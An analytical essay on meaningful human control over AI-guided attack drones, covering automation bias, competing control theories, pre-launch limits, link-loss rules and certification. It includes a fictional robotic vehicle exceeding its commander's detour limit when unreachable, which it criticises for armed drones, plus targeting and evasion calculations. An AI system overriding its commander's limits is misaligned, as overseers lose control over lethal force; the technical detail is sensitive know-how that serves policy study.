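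The Board's public summary doesn't give the number of seconds each crew had, but it describes a largely automatic operating procedure for Patriot and operators whom the Army had trained to trust the software. That approach makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when a crew that hesitates may die. In 30 days, however, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms against nine real missiles. A target detector that searches an area full of civilian cars has the same problem.

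Two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. More alert crews might have prevented this, but crews also need practice to stay alert. The Army admitted in a briefing that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

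### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system used in the Gaza war, is software that searches databases of suspected combatants and recommends people to target. It isn't a drone and doesn't guide one, but reports from 2024 about its use describe cursory human approval. Israeli intelligence sources told journalists that officers often spent only seconds on a recommendation before approving a strike.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

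Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds was "likely incorrect". In a footnote based on later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept before a strike. Both explanations could be true, since a commander can accept weak evidence and also leave little time to check it, but they call for different remedies. More time per target would help an officer who is rushing, but it would do little if the rules allow a strike on someone who is only probably a fighter, because a careful officer would approve that strike too.

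### When people do catch the machine's mistakes

The cadets rejected most of the wrong advice, largely because they could see the features that distinguished the two kinds of aircraft and had already decided for themselves. An operator would have the same advantages if given a clear view of the vehicle and required to identify it before the software shows its label. That takes time, so it may be practical when the target is a supply depot but not when the drone is five seconds from impact.

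Good software can make human checking worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong 10% of the time and its operators catch 80% of the mistakes, so two of every hundred suggestions lead to wrong strikes. If a better program is wrong 1% of the time, but its operators trust it more and catch only 30% of the mistakes, there are 0.7 wrong strikes per hundred suggestions. The better program is still safer overall, but its operators prevent only 0.3 wrong strikes per hundred suggestions instead of eight, so an army would be mistaken to count on them as its main safeguard.

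Operators also need to know how reliable the software is. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as having had "extensive testing" as for one described as still in testing, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had heard, but the experimenters had assigned the descriptions at random, regardless of whether the advice was right. A crew that relies on a manufacturer's inflated test results would misplace its trust in the same way.

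Some display fixes are simple. After the Vincennes incident, the investigators asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screen, and Crowe wanted the vital data separated from the rest so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. Adding an explanation of the software's reasoning is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which misplaced trust was more likely when explanations were too simple or too hard to follow, and designs that got people to check the output independently worked best.

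The Cipher Brief proposes limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive and treating approval rates near 100% as a warning sign. The limit follows from the workload calculation. Approval rates need careful interpretation, because operators should approve 99% of suggestions if 99% are right. An army could test whether operators are still checking suggestions by inserting known mistakes into exercises and counting how many they catch. In 1988, the Vincennes inquiry similarly recommended that live missile exercises include target drones flying like airliners.

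Training can help, but completing it doesn't guarantee skill. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army research team called for more effective operator control and a reassessment of how much expertise crews needed, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory then followed a unit that trained on new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006. The unit was completing its training events, but its crews were not meeting performance objectives.

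## What makes human control over an attack meaningful?

A person who can approve or refuse a strike may still be too rushed, tired or misinformed to decide well. In 2013 campaigners began to demand "meaningful human control", meaning more than a human somewhere in the loop. People have disagreed ever since about what else it requires, and two imaginary attacks show how the main accounts differ.

In the *lock-on case*, an operator watches a military vehicle on video for a minute, marks it from 500 m away, and loses the link at that moment. Terminal guidance flies the drone into the vehicle 25 seconds later. In the *search case*, a crew sends a drone with no link to search a grid square for up to twenty minutes and dive at the first military vehicle its software recognises. No human sees that vehicle before the strike.

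### Article 36's original demand

*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British weapons policy campaign group Article 36, responded to an apparent contradiction in British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence said that, once drones could search for a type of target and report back, it would be "only a small technical step" to let them fire based on their own sensor data. The note added that this could be entirely legal.

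Article 36 observed that a human always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, and argued that this alone is not enough. It asked for three things in each individual attack. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a specific object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

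The lock-on case meets these requirements if the operator saw enough of the surroundings. None of the three mentions being able to stop an attack once it has begun, so the 25 seconds matter only because the operator's information gets older. The search case does not meet the requirements, because the crew set parameters and never learned why the drone picked that vehicle.

Article 36 also worried about a weapon carrying out several attacks when each needed its own timely consideration. A one-way drone can strike only once, so this concern hardly applies to a single drone. It would apply if an army launched fifty of them over several villages on one order.

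### Adding the power to intervene

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the demand in a briefing for delegates to the UN weapons talks. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, list four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context
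- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

The main addition is the potential for intervention, and the lock-on case seems to fail that requirement. But Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", so a drone would arguably qualify if it kept a detector running and turned away when someone walked up to the vehicle. On that reading, if two crews marked the same vehicle and both lost their link, only the crew whose drone had the detector would have meaningful control.

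That makes sense for the person walking up to the vehicle, who is safe as long as something turns the drone away, but it is an odd result for a theory of *human* control. Roff and Moyes also write that the key is to have people who can act and intervene, which suggests that it matters whether a person can turn the drone away.

Timing is a problem in the search case because a human must start the attack while the information behind it is still relevant, and the crew's information will be at least twenty minutes old by the end if the search runs its full length. Roff and Moyes add that commanders can predict less when the weapon is less reliable, the environment more complex, the area wider or the duration longer. These are matters of degree, so a two-minute search of a bare field that a reconnaissance drone has just filmed might still be under meaningful human control.

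They are stricter about repeated attacks. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order, and someone at the tactical level has to judge each attack, so a general's order for the whole campaign doesn't count. They concede that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins, so an army could call a whole afternoon of strikes a single attack. They want a requirement of human control partly to prevent armies from defining "attack" that broadly.

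### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt a theory from the philosophy of free will by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to this theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. A driver on an empty street controls her car in this sense because she would brake if a child ran out.

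Applied to machines, this gives two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition mentions a link. The test for tracking is what the drone would do if the facts changed. Suppose a child reaches the vehicle ten seconds after lock-on. The operator now has a strong reason to call off the strike, but the drone flies on. So the lock-on case fails the tracking condition in its last 25 seconds, even though a human picked the target. It easily meets the tracing condition, provided the operator understood how terminal guidance works.

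A searching drone whose software reliably recognised and spared civilians, the wounded and people surrendering would track its crew's reasons better than the locked-on drone, even though no human chose its target. Real detectors are far less reliable, and a searching drone whose software may mistake a tractor for a tank fails badly at tracking those reasons. But on this theory the failure is technical, and engineers could in principle fix it.

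Article 36 would reject even perfect software. The British doctrine note had said that distinction and proportionality are difficult for a machine to "solve". Article 36 replied that these rules have no definitive solutions, and that they get their force from people who could break them and choose to comply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, build on a family of theories in which people can sometimes delegate to a machine without losing responsibility. Better software could narrow many disagreements about drones, but it wouldn't narrow this disagreement about delegation.

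Taken strictly, no artillery shell seems to meet the tracking condition, since a shell can't respond to anything after it is fired. A defender could reply that the crew and the weapon should be assessed together. A crew that refuses to lock on near a busy shop has already responded to the possibility that a child is there. On that reading, locking on meets the condition on an empty road but not outside the shop, which seems right and gives crews a standard they can act on.

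Tracing also has a weakness, because the one human who understands the system might be a programmer far from the front who has no say in the attack, while the crew that launches the drone might know only the manufacturer's advertised hit rate.

### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the interface

In 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC proposed a more practical scheme that sorts the measures for keeping an attack under control into three groups. Limits on the weapon restrict the types of target it can attack, where and how long it can operate, and what it does when something fails. Limits on the environment keep the weapon and civilians apart, for instance with barriers and warnings. Requirements for human-machine interaction ensure that people can supervise the weapon and step in.

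The right mix depends on the situation. In the lock-on case nobody can supervise the final approach, but the weapon's limits are very tight: one vehicle, a few hundred metres and 25 seconds. The search case also lacks supervision, and its limits on the weapon are much looser, so nearly everything depends on whether civilians are present. An emptied strip of front line might do, and an inhabited town would not. (Whether a crew can rely on such limits in practice is a separate question.)

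### Judgment or command instead of control

The American directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a passage that calls "judgment" a "more passive" word than "control", because a commander can finish judging before the drone takes off. But requiring judgment has the advantage of ruling out an operator who approves everything the software marks, since that operator has physical control but exercises no judgment. The word "appropriate", however, is so vague that an outsider can check little. The lock-on case meets the American standard, and so does the search case if the commander thought properly about the launch.

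Diplomats in the UN expert group now combine the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). Hepworth and colleagues, like an earlier writer, want to replace "control" with "command", but they and that writer mean different things by "command".

*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) borrows an idea from medicine. A patient can write an advance care directive, which tells doctors what to do once the patient can no longer decide. Devitt suggests that commanders write an "advance control directive" for periods when nobody can intervene. They would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and operational experts while not under time pressure. Simulations would slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones so that a human could follow them.

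The directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather in which it works, the missions it may carry out and the commander's attitude to risk. It would also specify which behaviour the manufacturer is responsible for, which the commander is responsible for, and what the system must record for later review. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified at all, it needs such a document, but she does not endorse any particular weapon.

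Either case could meet this standard. In the lock-on case, the directive would have to specify whether the drone should continue if the link fails after the operator marks the target. Directives are meant for missions like the search case. A signature isn't enough, though, because in Devitt's view a commander who signs with only partial information cannot be fully responsible for what follows.

Devitt also reports a serious problem with her model. Ample evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what actually happens. She answers that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change their minds. She is right that machines can be restricted, but their consistency does not solve the problem, since a drone that sticks to its directive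 after the situation has changed will more reliably do the wrong thing. In a 2016 briefing, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman makes the related argument that military rules, unlike the rules in a program, always require interpretation. If a drone has no link, nobody can interpret its directive during the mission.

Hepworth and colleagues model their version of human control on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that constant oversight depends on a link the enemy can attack, so commanders should delegate local decisions to machines "within certified and bounded behaviour".

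In one fictional example, an unarmed robotic vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander has told it to ask for guidance if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the purpose of the journey is to save the soldier. The commander approves when the message arrives.

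This is plainly the right outcome for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in an armed drone. A drone told to stay inside a grid square might follow a lorry out of it as soon as jamming cut the link, because the commander wanted vehicles destroyed. Its limits would then stop working when nobody could reach it, which is when the crew needs them most. Hepworth and colleagues also require communication between commander and machine, so their proposal suits an unreliable link better than a lost one. They would presumably approve the search case within certified bounds, but that is safe only if the software cannot relax those bounds itself.

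### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | Lock-on case | Search case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Passes if the operator saw enough | Fails |
| Roff and Moyes | Passes only if something can still break off the attack | Fails unless the search is short and the information fresh |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on whether the crew allowed for people arriving | Fails with present software |
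| SIPRI and the ICRC | Passes, because the limits on the weapon are tight | Depends mostly on whether civilians are present |
| American directive | Passes | Passes if the commander's judgment was appropriate |
| Devitt | Passes if the directive covers a lost link | Passes if the weapon is justified and the directive sound |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Passes | Passes within certified bounds |

Most of the disagreement is about the search case, where the crew may have planned very well but made no decision about the specific vehicle it destroyed. The question is whether planning can count as control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an earlier round of the same dispute. Roorda held that following NATO's targeting procedures could preserve human control. Others, including Asaro, insisted that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

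*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is not about weapons, but its theory helps explain why both sides can sound right. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. Suppose an army sends a hundred searching drones and ninety of them hit military vehicles. The army has achieved its goal of thinning out enemy transport, but it had no control over whether any particular strike would hit a military lorry or a farmer's.

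The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify what humans must control. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that the advocacy group Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but that others soon dropped those words. Some readers took the phrase to mean control over weapon systems, and others control over the functions that select and strike targets. For protecting civilians, the individual attack is the right level, because a low average rate of harm across many attacks doesn't help a civilian who is harmed in one of them.

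### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". An engineer building a drone can't work out from the phrase "meaningful human control" how close to the target the drone must keep its link to the operator, or how much of the street the operator must see.

Before Ekelhof wrote, Article 36 (2016) said it had always presented "meaningful human control" as a way to structure the debate. Roff and Moyes similarly say that "meaningful" only marks a standard that states still have to define, and that where to draw the line is a political choice. Both describe fairly how the phrase came about, but they also concede Ekelhof's point, because engineers have nothing to work with until states define the standard.

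A more convincing reply is that the detailed accounts already exclude some designs. Article 36's information requirement excludes a screen that shows a box and a label but not the surroundings. Roff and Moyes exclude a reusable drone that bombs one target and flies on to the next without a new order. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked on turning the tracking condition into more specific design requirements for cars that switch between human and automatic driving. This is some evidence that designers can use the idea, although roads have agreed rules and no enemy trying to fool the car. The law of war also functions with open standards. Devitt notes that courts judge proportionality by what a "reasonable military commander" would have done.

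The phrase "meaningful human control" also covers two aims, assigning responsibility and protecting people, and this ambiguity may be harder to fix. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. An army could close that gap by having an informed commander sign for every drone sent to search for targets. It would then know whom to blame, but the drones might hit just as many farmers as before. Control meant to protect people has to affect what the drones hit.

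### Missiles have flown without a veto for decades

Many missiles can't be recalled either. Some, such as those that home in on radars, already fall under the standard definition of autonomous weapons, as Lundgren and Wood note, yet few people regard them all as out of human control. In a 2013 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, a British minister said that some defensive systems could run automatically but that a person always set the parameters. If that much control was acceptable for missiles, it is hard to see why drones should need more.

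This objection is partly right. Control can't require a veto that lasts until impact, because a shooter can control a shot without being able to stop the bullet after firing. Anyone who thinks control requires the power to intervene therefore has to say how late in the attack that power must last.

How far the case for automatic weapons extends to AI-guided drones depends on how similar the weapons are. Article 36 says that this case rests on the operator understanding what will trigger the sensor and controlling where or for how long it is active. A ship's gun that fires at fast objects flying towards it over open sea fits that description well. The 2011 doctrine note similarly said that some autonomy was probably already achievable for easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, and cited data from two British missiles, Brimstone and ALARM. It said this would probably be of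 little help to aircraft on long missions over cluttered towns and coasts.

The missile precedent therefore applies fairly well to the lock-on case, because the drone pursues one known object for less than half a minute. It applies poorly to the search case, because the search lasts up to twenty minutes and a neural network's score triggers the strike. A crew can predict that score much less easily than a radar seeker's response to a known frequency.

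### The conditions most accounts share

Drawing on two earlier reviews, Hepworth and colleagues identify four elements that existing definitions of meaningful human control share: informed and trained operators, an effective way to intervene with enough time to use it, thoroughly tested and predictable systems, and accountability. Splitting the second element into the time to decide and the power to refuse gives five conditions.

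- Knowledge: whoever decides on the strike understands the weapon, the target and the surroundings. The crew can learn this before launch or lock-on without a link to the drone, if it has another source, but **it needs a live link** to see what the drone sees afterwards.
- Time: that person has long enough to take in the information and decide. A decision before launch needs no link. **Reconsidering during the flight needs a live link.**
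- Authority: that person can refuse the attack and knows that refusal is a real option. Refusing to launch needs no link. **Calling off a drone in flight needs a live link**, unless one accepts, as Roff and Moyes seem to, that software may break off the attack instead.
- Predictable behaviour: the weapon does what its crew expects, including when the link fails. This needs no link.
- An answerable person: someone identifiable has to answer for the outcome. This needs no link, but a drone that never transmits its records can leave investigators with little evidence of what happened.

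## Can a commander keep control by setting limits before launch?

A crew that expects to lose its link can still decide, before take-off, what the drone may hit, where, for how long, and what it does when contact ends. A draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. It adds that the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, which would rule out a drone that learns in flight to attack something new. (The group changed parts of the text before adopting a final version in September 2026.)

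States and campaigners disagree about whether limits set before launch are enough on their own. The ICRC (2022) lists them alongside effective human supervision and timely intervention, so it doesn't treat them as a replacement for a working link to the drone. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September that it did not read the group's text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

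The limits depend on different parts of the drone. A limit on target type is only as reliable as the recognition software, and a limit on area is only as reliable as the drone's estimate of its own position. A time limit needs little more than a clock. A crew can limit the number of strikes without relying on anything on board, because three one-way drones can make at most three strikes.

### Target type

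The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Its counterexample is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily before going back to carrying civilians. A commander's decision to attack the bus may be right at launch but wrong twenty minutes later. A tank is very likely to still be a military object by then, so a decision to attack one stays valid for longer.

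The ICRC would also ban target profiles that represent people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

When applying a limit on target types, it is safer to keep "civilian car" in the detector's list of classes and forbid attacks on that class than to delete it. Without the class, the detector might label some cars as trucks.

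The restriction keeps the army from attacking many enemy vehicles, since soldiers also travel in pickups and vans. It also doesn't protect someone standing beside a real tank.

### Time

Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random at an average rate of 0.5 an hour. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is 1 − e^(−0.5t), which is 8% for ten minutes and 63% for two hours.

The period should be measured from when somebody last looked at the area. If the crew relies on footage that is 30 minutes old at launch, and the drone flies for ten minutes and searches for ten, the period is 50 minutes and the chance is 34%.

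If the detector wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, as in the earlier example, the chance of a false target in the area is about 2% over two hours and 0.17% over ten minutes. But an army that opens fifty such areas for two hours each should expect about one false target.

Arrivals also stop being random when people flee. If shelling starts in the next village and ten cars an hour come through, there is an 81% chance that at least one will arrive even in a ten-minute window.

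### Area

If a drone's position error is 2% of the distance it has flown, the error after 10 km is 200 m. A boundary drawn 150 m short of a school would then not protect it, because the drone could be over the playground while its computer still places the drone inside the boundary.

The crew can compensate by making the drone stay away from the edges. This is what remains of an area 1 km square if the drone keeps a margin equal to its error on every side:

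| Distance flown | Position error | Share of the area still usable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 km | 100 m | 64% |
| 10 km | 200 m | 36% |
| 20 km | 400 m | 4% |
| 25 km | 500 m | None |

Searching adds to the distance flown. Ten minutes at 20 m/s adds 12 km, which would bring the position error to 440 m for a drone that had already flown 10 km. Circling cancels some of this error, and terrain matching, where it works, can remove most of it.

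The margin needed also depends on whether 200 m is the largest error or a typical one. If errors towards the school follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 m, a drone that computes its position as 200 m inside the boundary has about a 16% chance of being outside it. Cutting that chance to one in a thousand would require a margin of about 620 m.

The limit should apply to the target's position as well as the drone's, since a drone inside the area can see and dive at something outside it. The software has to estimate the target's position from the camera's angle, and for a drone 100 m up looking 500 m ahead, a one-degree error shifts the estimate by about 50 m.

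### What the drone does when the link drops

A drone that loses its link can crash or disarm itself, fly home, land, or carry on with the attack.

Having a drone break off its attack when it loses contact protects civilians best, provided the drone comes down somewhere harmless. But if every drone did this, a jammer beside a tank would fully protect it from them, and the attacking army would have gained nothing from onboard guidance.

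To return home, a drone with 20 minutes of battery has to turn back after about ten, and it arrives at the crew's position with a live warhead. Landing where it is saves the battery but leaves explosives where a child may find them, so the drone also needs a fuse that disarms itself. The UN draft therefore mentions self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation.

Continuing an attack after losing contact is easiest to defend when a human has already marked the target and the approach is short. A crew could allow the drone to continue only if the operator confirmed the target in the 30 seconds before contact was lost, or 600 m of flight at 20 m/s. A drone that loses contact before anyone has marked a target would return home. This rule keeps most of the benefit of terminal guidance and prevents jamming from turning a supervised drone into one that selects its own targets.

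American policy already contains a version of a break-off rule, though it depends on time and area rather than on loss of the link itself. The Pentagon's directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone with no link can't get that input, so it must end the attack. Paul Scharre, commenting on the text for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the original directive required a limit only on time. He reads the new wording as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography".

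### Carey's proposal

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, builds a full system of command from these limits in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). His premise is that the war in Ukraine has left human approval of every strike "effectively dead". Approval needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention, and he argues that jamming and the number of drones have undermined all three. He also quotes a British minister who said that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to take the human out "when required".

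Calling human approval "dead" in this war is an exaggeration, since people still seem to pilot most of the drones at the front. American designers are also still building systems that rely on approval. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* describes Lattice, software for teams of uncrewed aircraft that proposes actions but leaves the use of lethal force to a person. Carey concedes that approval can still work over fibre-optic cable or where there is little jamming. He argues only that it can't be the *main* safeguard, because electronic warfare removes the conditions it needs. That is true mainly of drones sent beyond the reach of a cable.

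He adds that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because human approval makes the machine's judgement look like a person's. That happens when operators approve everything, but not when an operator studies a vehicle for a minute and then loses the link.

Instead of approval, Carey wants commanders to make two decisions that they can make slowly and put on record. First, they choose a program, which sets the types of target the drone may engage, the rules it applies and how much it does alone. Each type of drone would have a certified rating for each program. Second, they map the battlefield by dividing it into cells, giving each a risk class, and setting the highest level of autonomy allowed there during a fixed period.

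Suppose a drone takes off at 14:00. It crosses an inhabited village with its targeting switched off. At 14:09 it enters a cell that the commander has classed as free of civilians and friendly troops and opened until 14:20 for attacks on armoured vehicles. At 14:20 it drops to its most restrictive mode, whatever is in front of the camera. No one has to send it a message, because the lines and times were on board from the start. (If an approach takes 25 seconds, the last one has to begin by 14:19:35, or the drone needs a rule for a window that closes in mid-dive.)

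Carey gives three reasons why the program alone would not be enough. Choosing a program for each vehicle suits a slow warship better than a swarm. One flight may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, each of which calls for different rules. And nobody can change the program in flight without a communications link.

The last reason counts against the map as well. If a family drives into an open cell at 14:12, the commander can close the cell at headquarters, but the drone will keep using the old map until 14:20. The map's expiry limits the damage, so without a veto, the family's protection depends mostly on how short the window is.

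Carey would set a lower limit on autonomy in a cell containing a hospital, but would still let a drone choose targets there if its rating were high enough. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present. The two therefore agree about a stretch of the front that civilians have left, but not about towns. In towns, Carey's scheme depends on certifying the drone, and nobody has yet shown how a drone could qualify.

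### Aegis, kill boxes and no-fire areas

Carey cites Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes, as a precedent for choosing a program. The commander of an Aegis ship selects a doctrine, a set of rules that fixes how much the system does alone against each kind of threat, so he doesn't have to approve every interception. This is a real case of control set in advance, but the ship is defending itself, usually over open water, and its crew stays on board, ready to switch the system off.

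Carey cites kill boxes and no-fire areas in support of the map. A kill box is a grid square that commanders open and close for attack at set times. A pilot entering an open kill box can attack without clearing each target with the ground commander, but still has to identify what is there. The kill box therefore supports Carey's claim that armies know how to draw and time such cells, but gives little support for leaving identification to software. A no-fire area is a closer match, since a drone can obey it if it can determine its own location.

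Carey also mentions declared minefields, but they are an awkward precedent because mines stay active long after the commander's reasons for laying them have gone. Carey's expiry times would prevent this.

### Can anyone keep the map accurate?

Carey says "the real work" is getting the designations right and keeping them right as the battle moves. He cites a Ukrainian commander's estimate that the kill zone is about 25 km deep on each side of the line. At that depth, one side of a 100 km stretch of front would contain 2,500 cells of one square kilometre. Reviewing each cell every two hours would require 30,000 decisions a day, or 1,000 hours of work at two minutes per decision.

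A staff could avoid most of this by keeping every cell closed unless someone wants to attack there. Fifty open cells would need 600 decisions a day, or 20 hours of work, which a handful of officers could do. The other ways to save labour are larger cells, longer windows and software-drafted maps. Carey welcomes machine-drafted maps as long as humans decide. But an officer who approves 600 drafts a day, nearly all of them fine, is much like an operator who approves targets, and one wrong approval exposes a whole square kilometre to attack.

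Civilians also stay behind in places that armies mark as empty. If ten households remain in an evacuated village and reconnaissance has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only 35%. People in cellars are harder to find than this example assumes, and they still come outside for water.

Labeling an area "empty" can make this worse. craigssmith argues that the more a commander can assume that anyone moving in an area is hostile, the easier it becomes to justify machine attacks there, until the commander is approving the killing of anything the machine identifies inside it. The Ukrainian "Terminator" test came close to this because it limited the area and almost nothing else. Limiting the drones to tanks would have given a villager some protection even though the map was wrong. The limits therefore work best together, and an army that drops the limit on target type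 because an area is "empty" relies entirely on the map to protect civilians.

Commanders have a motive to draw low-risk cells generously, since the label lets them use more drones with fewer restrictions. Carey proposes recording an author, a rating, a timestamp and an expiry for every boundary, so that investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly. That would deter some carelessness, but investigators open a case only when they hear of a victim, and a drone without a link can't send back pictures of one. Better checks would be to compare a random sample of cells with reconnaissance images, whether or not anybody complained, and to have officers outside the unit that wants to attack draw the cells.

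### Certifying software that changes every week

A limit is worth little unless tests have shown that the drone keeps to it. To be 95% confident that a drone leaves its cell on fewer than one flight in a hundred, testers need about 300 flights without a breach, and for one in a thousand they need about 3,000. These flights also have to resemble combat, with jamming and spoofing. Carey calls navigation drift a "characterizable engineering quantity", and says that a drone whose position estimate is too uncertain for a given cell should not be certified to operate autonomously there. That rule works for drift, which follows from the sensors, but spoofing depends on what the enemy tries next. A drone relying on a boundary should therefore probably ignore satellite signals that disagree with its other instruments.

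Engineers often retrain recognition software to keep up with new decoys and camouflage, and nobody can fly 3,000 tests every week to recheck it. One reply is to use a small, separate program that checks position and time and can block the warhead. This program need not change when the recognition software does, so it can stay certified. Carey says engineers already build limits of this kind, which hold "regardless of received instructions", into life-saving military drones.

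Engineers need to retest the detector after each change. They can run the new version overnight on thousands of stored, labelled images to check whether it has become worse at something it used to do well, but this won't show how it handles a decoy that appeared last week. Because detectors lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, a rating should state the terrain, season and software version it covers.

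American practice is moving towards faster deployment. In a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon tells the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". This rule is sensible for a new bracket or battery. But a retrained detector may make different mistakes even if it looks like the same product, so someone has to test it to find out whether the change is material. The memorandum doesn't cover attack drones, but a similar rule for them would have the same problem.

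Other American rules would help. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, software teams that use AI have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A U.S. Senate (2026) proposal would require routine testing of fielded systems throughout their lives. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate's armed services committee approved provisions that largely follow this proposal.

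It is unclear whether anyone would carry out the tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but a scheme like Carey's would need far more testing staff than these findings suggest the Pentagon has.

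### Could a drone call off its own attack?

The American rule on time and area already requires a drone to break off an attack in simple cases, which it can identify with a clock and a position estimate. A more ambitious proposal would also require it to break off when it detects something that would have made its operator stop, such as a person walking up to the target vehicle.

To call off an attack when a person appears, the drone has to keep its person detector running during the approach, recognise the person early enough, and have somewhere else to go. With the 640-pixel camera from the earlier examples, a standing person is 30 pixels tall at about 31 m. A drone flying at 20 m/s and turning with a sideways acceleration equal to gravity needs two seconds, or 40 m, to miss its target by 20 m. So if the detector needs 30 pixels, a drone with this cheap camera recognises the person too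 late. With three times as many pixels across the sensor, the person would be 30 pixels tall at about 94 m, which leaves 2.7 seconds before the drone has to start turning. Disarming the warhead is quicker than turning, but a damaged drone and its unexploded charge still land beside the person.

False alarms are another problem. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 750 frames during a 25-second approach. If the detector wrongly reported a person in 1% of them, with each error independent of the others, a drone that broke off at the first report would almost never finish an attack. Requiring a report in ten consecutive frames would remove most momentary errors, and the drone would fly only 7 m in that time, but this would not help if the detector mistook a bush for a person in every frame.

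The drone also needs a rule about whom to spare. Detectors cannot reliably recognise a civilian, a medic or someone surrendering. A rule such as "break off if anyone is within 20 m" is much easier to implement because the software only has to recognise a human shape, but it would also spare the tank's crew as they climb in. Many commanders would reject this rule for tanks but might accept it for a parked lorry.

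Still, refusal needs a less demanding certificate than target selection, because a mistaken refusal means only a lost drone and a missed target, as long as the drone has a safe place to come down. The enemy can exploit the rule by placing mannequins beside its tanks. A commander could respond by switching the rule off in map cells marked as free of civilians, but the safety of anyone still living there would then depend on the map again.

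## Do AI-guided drones harm more or fewer civilians than human pilots?

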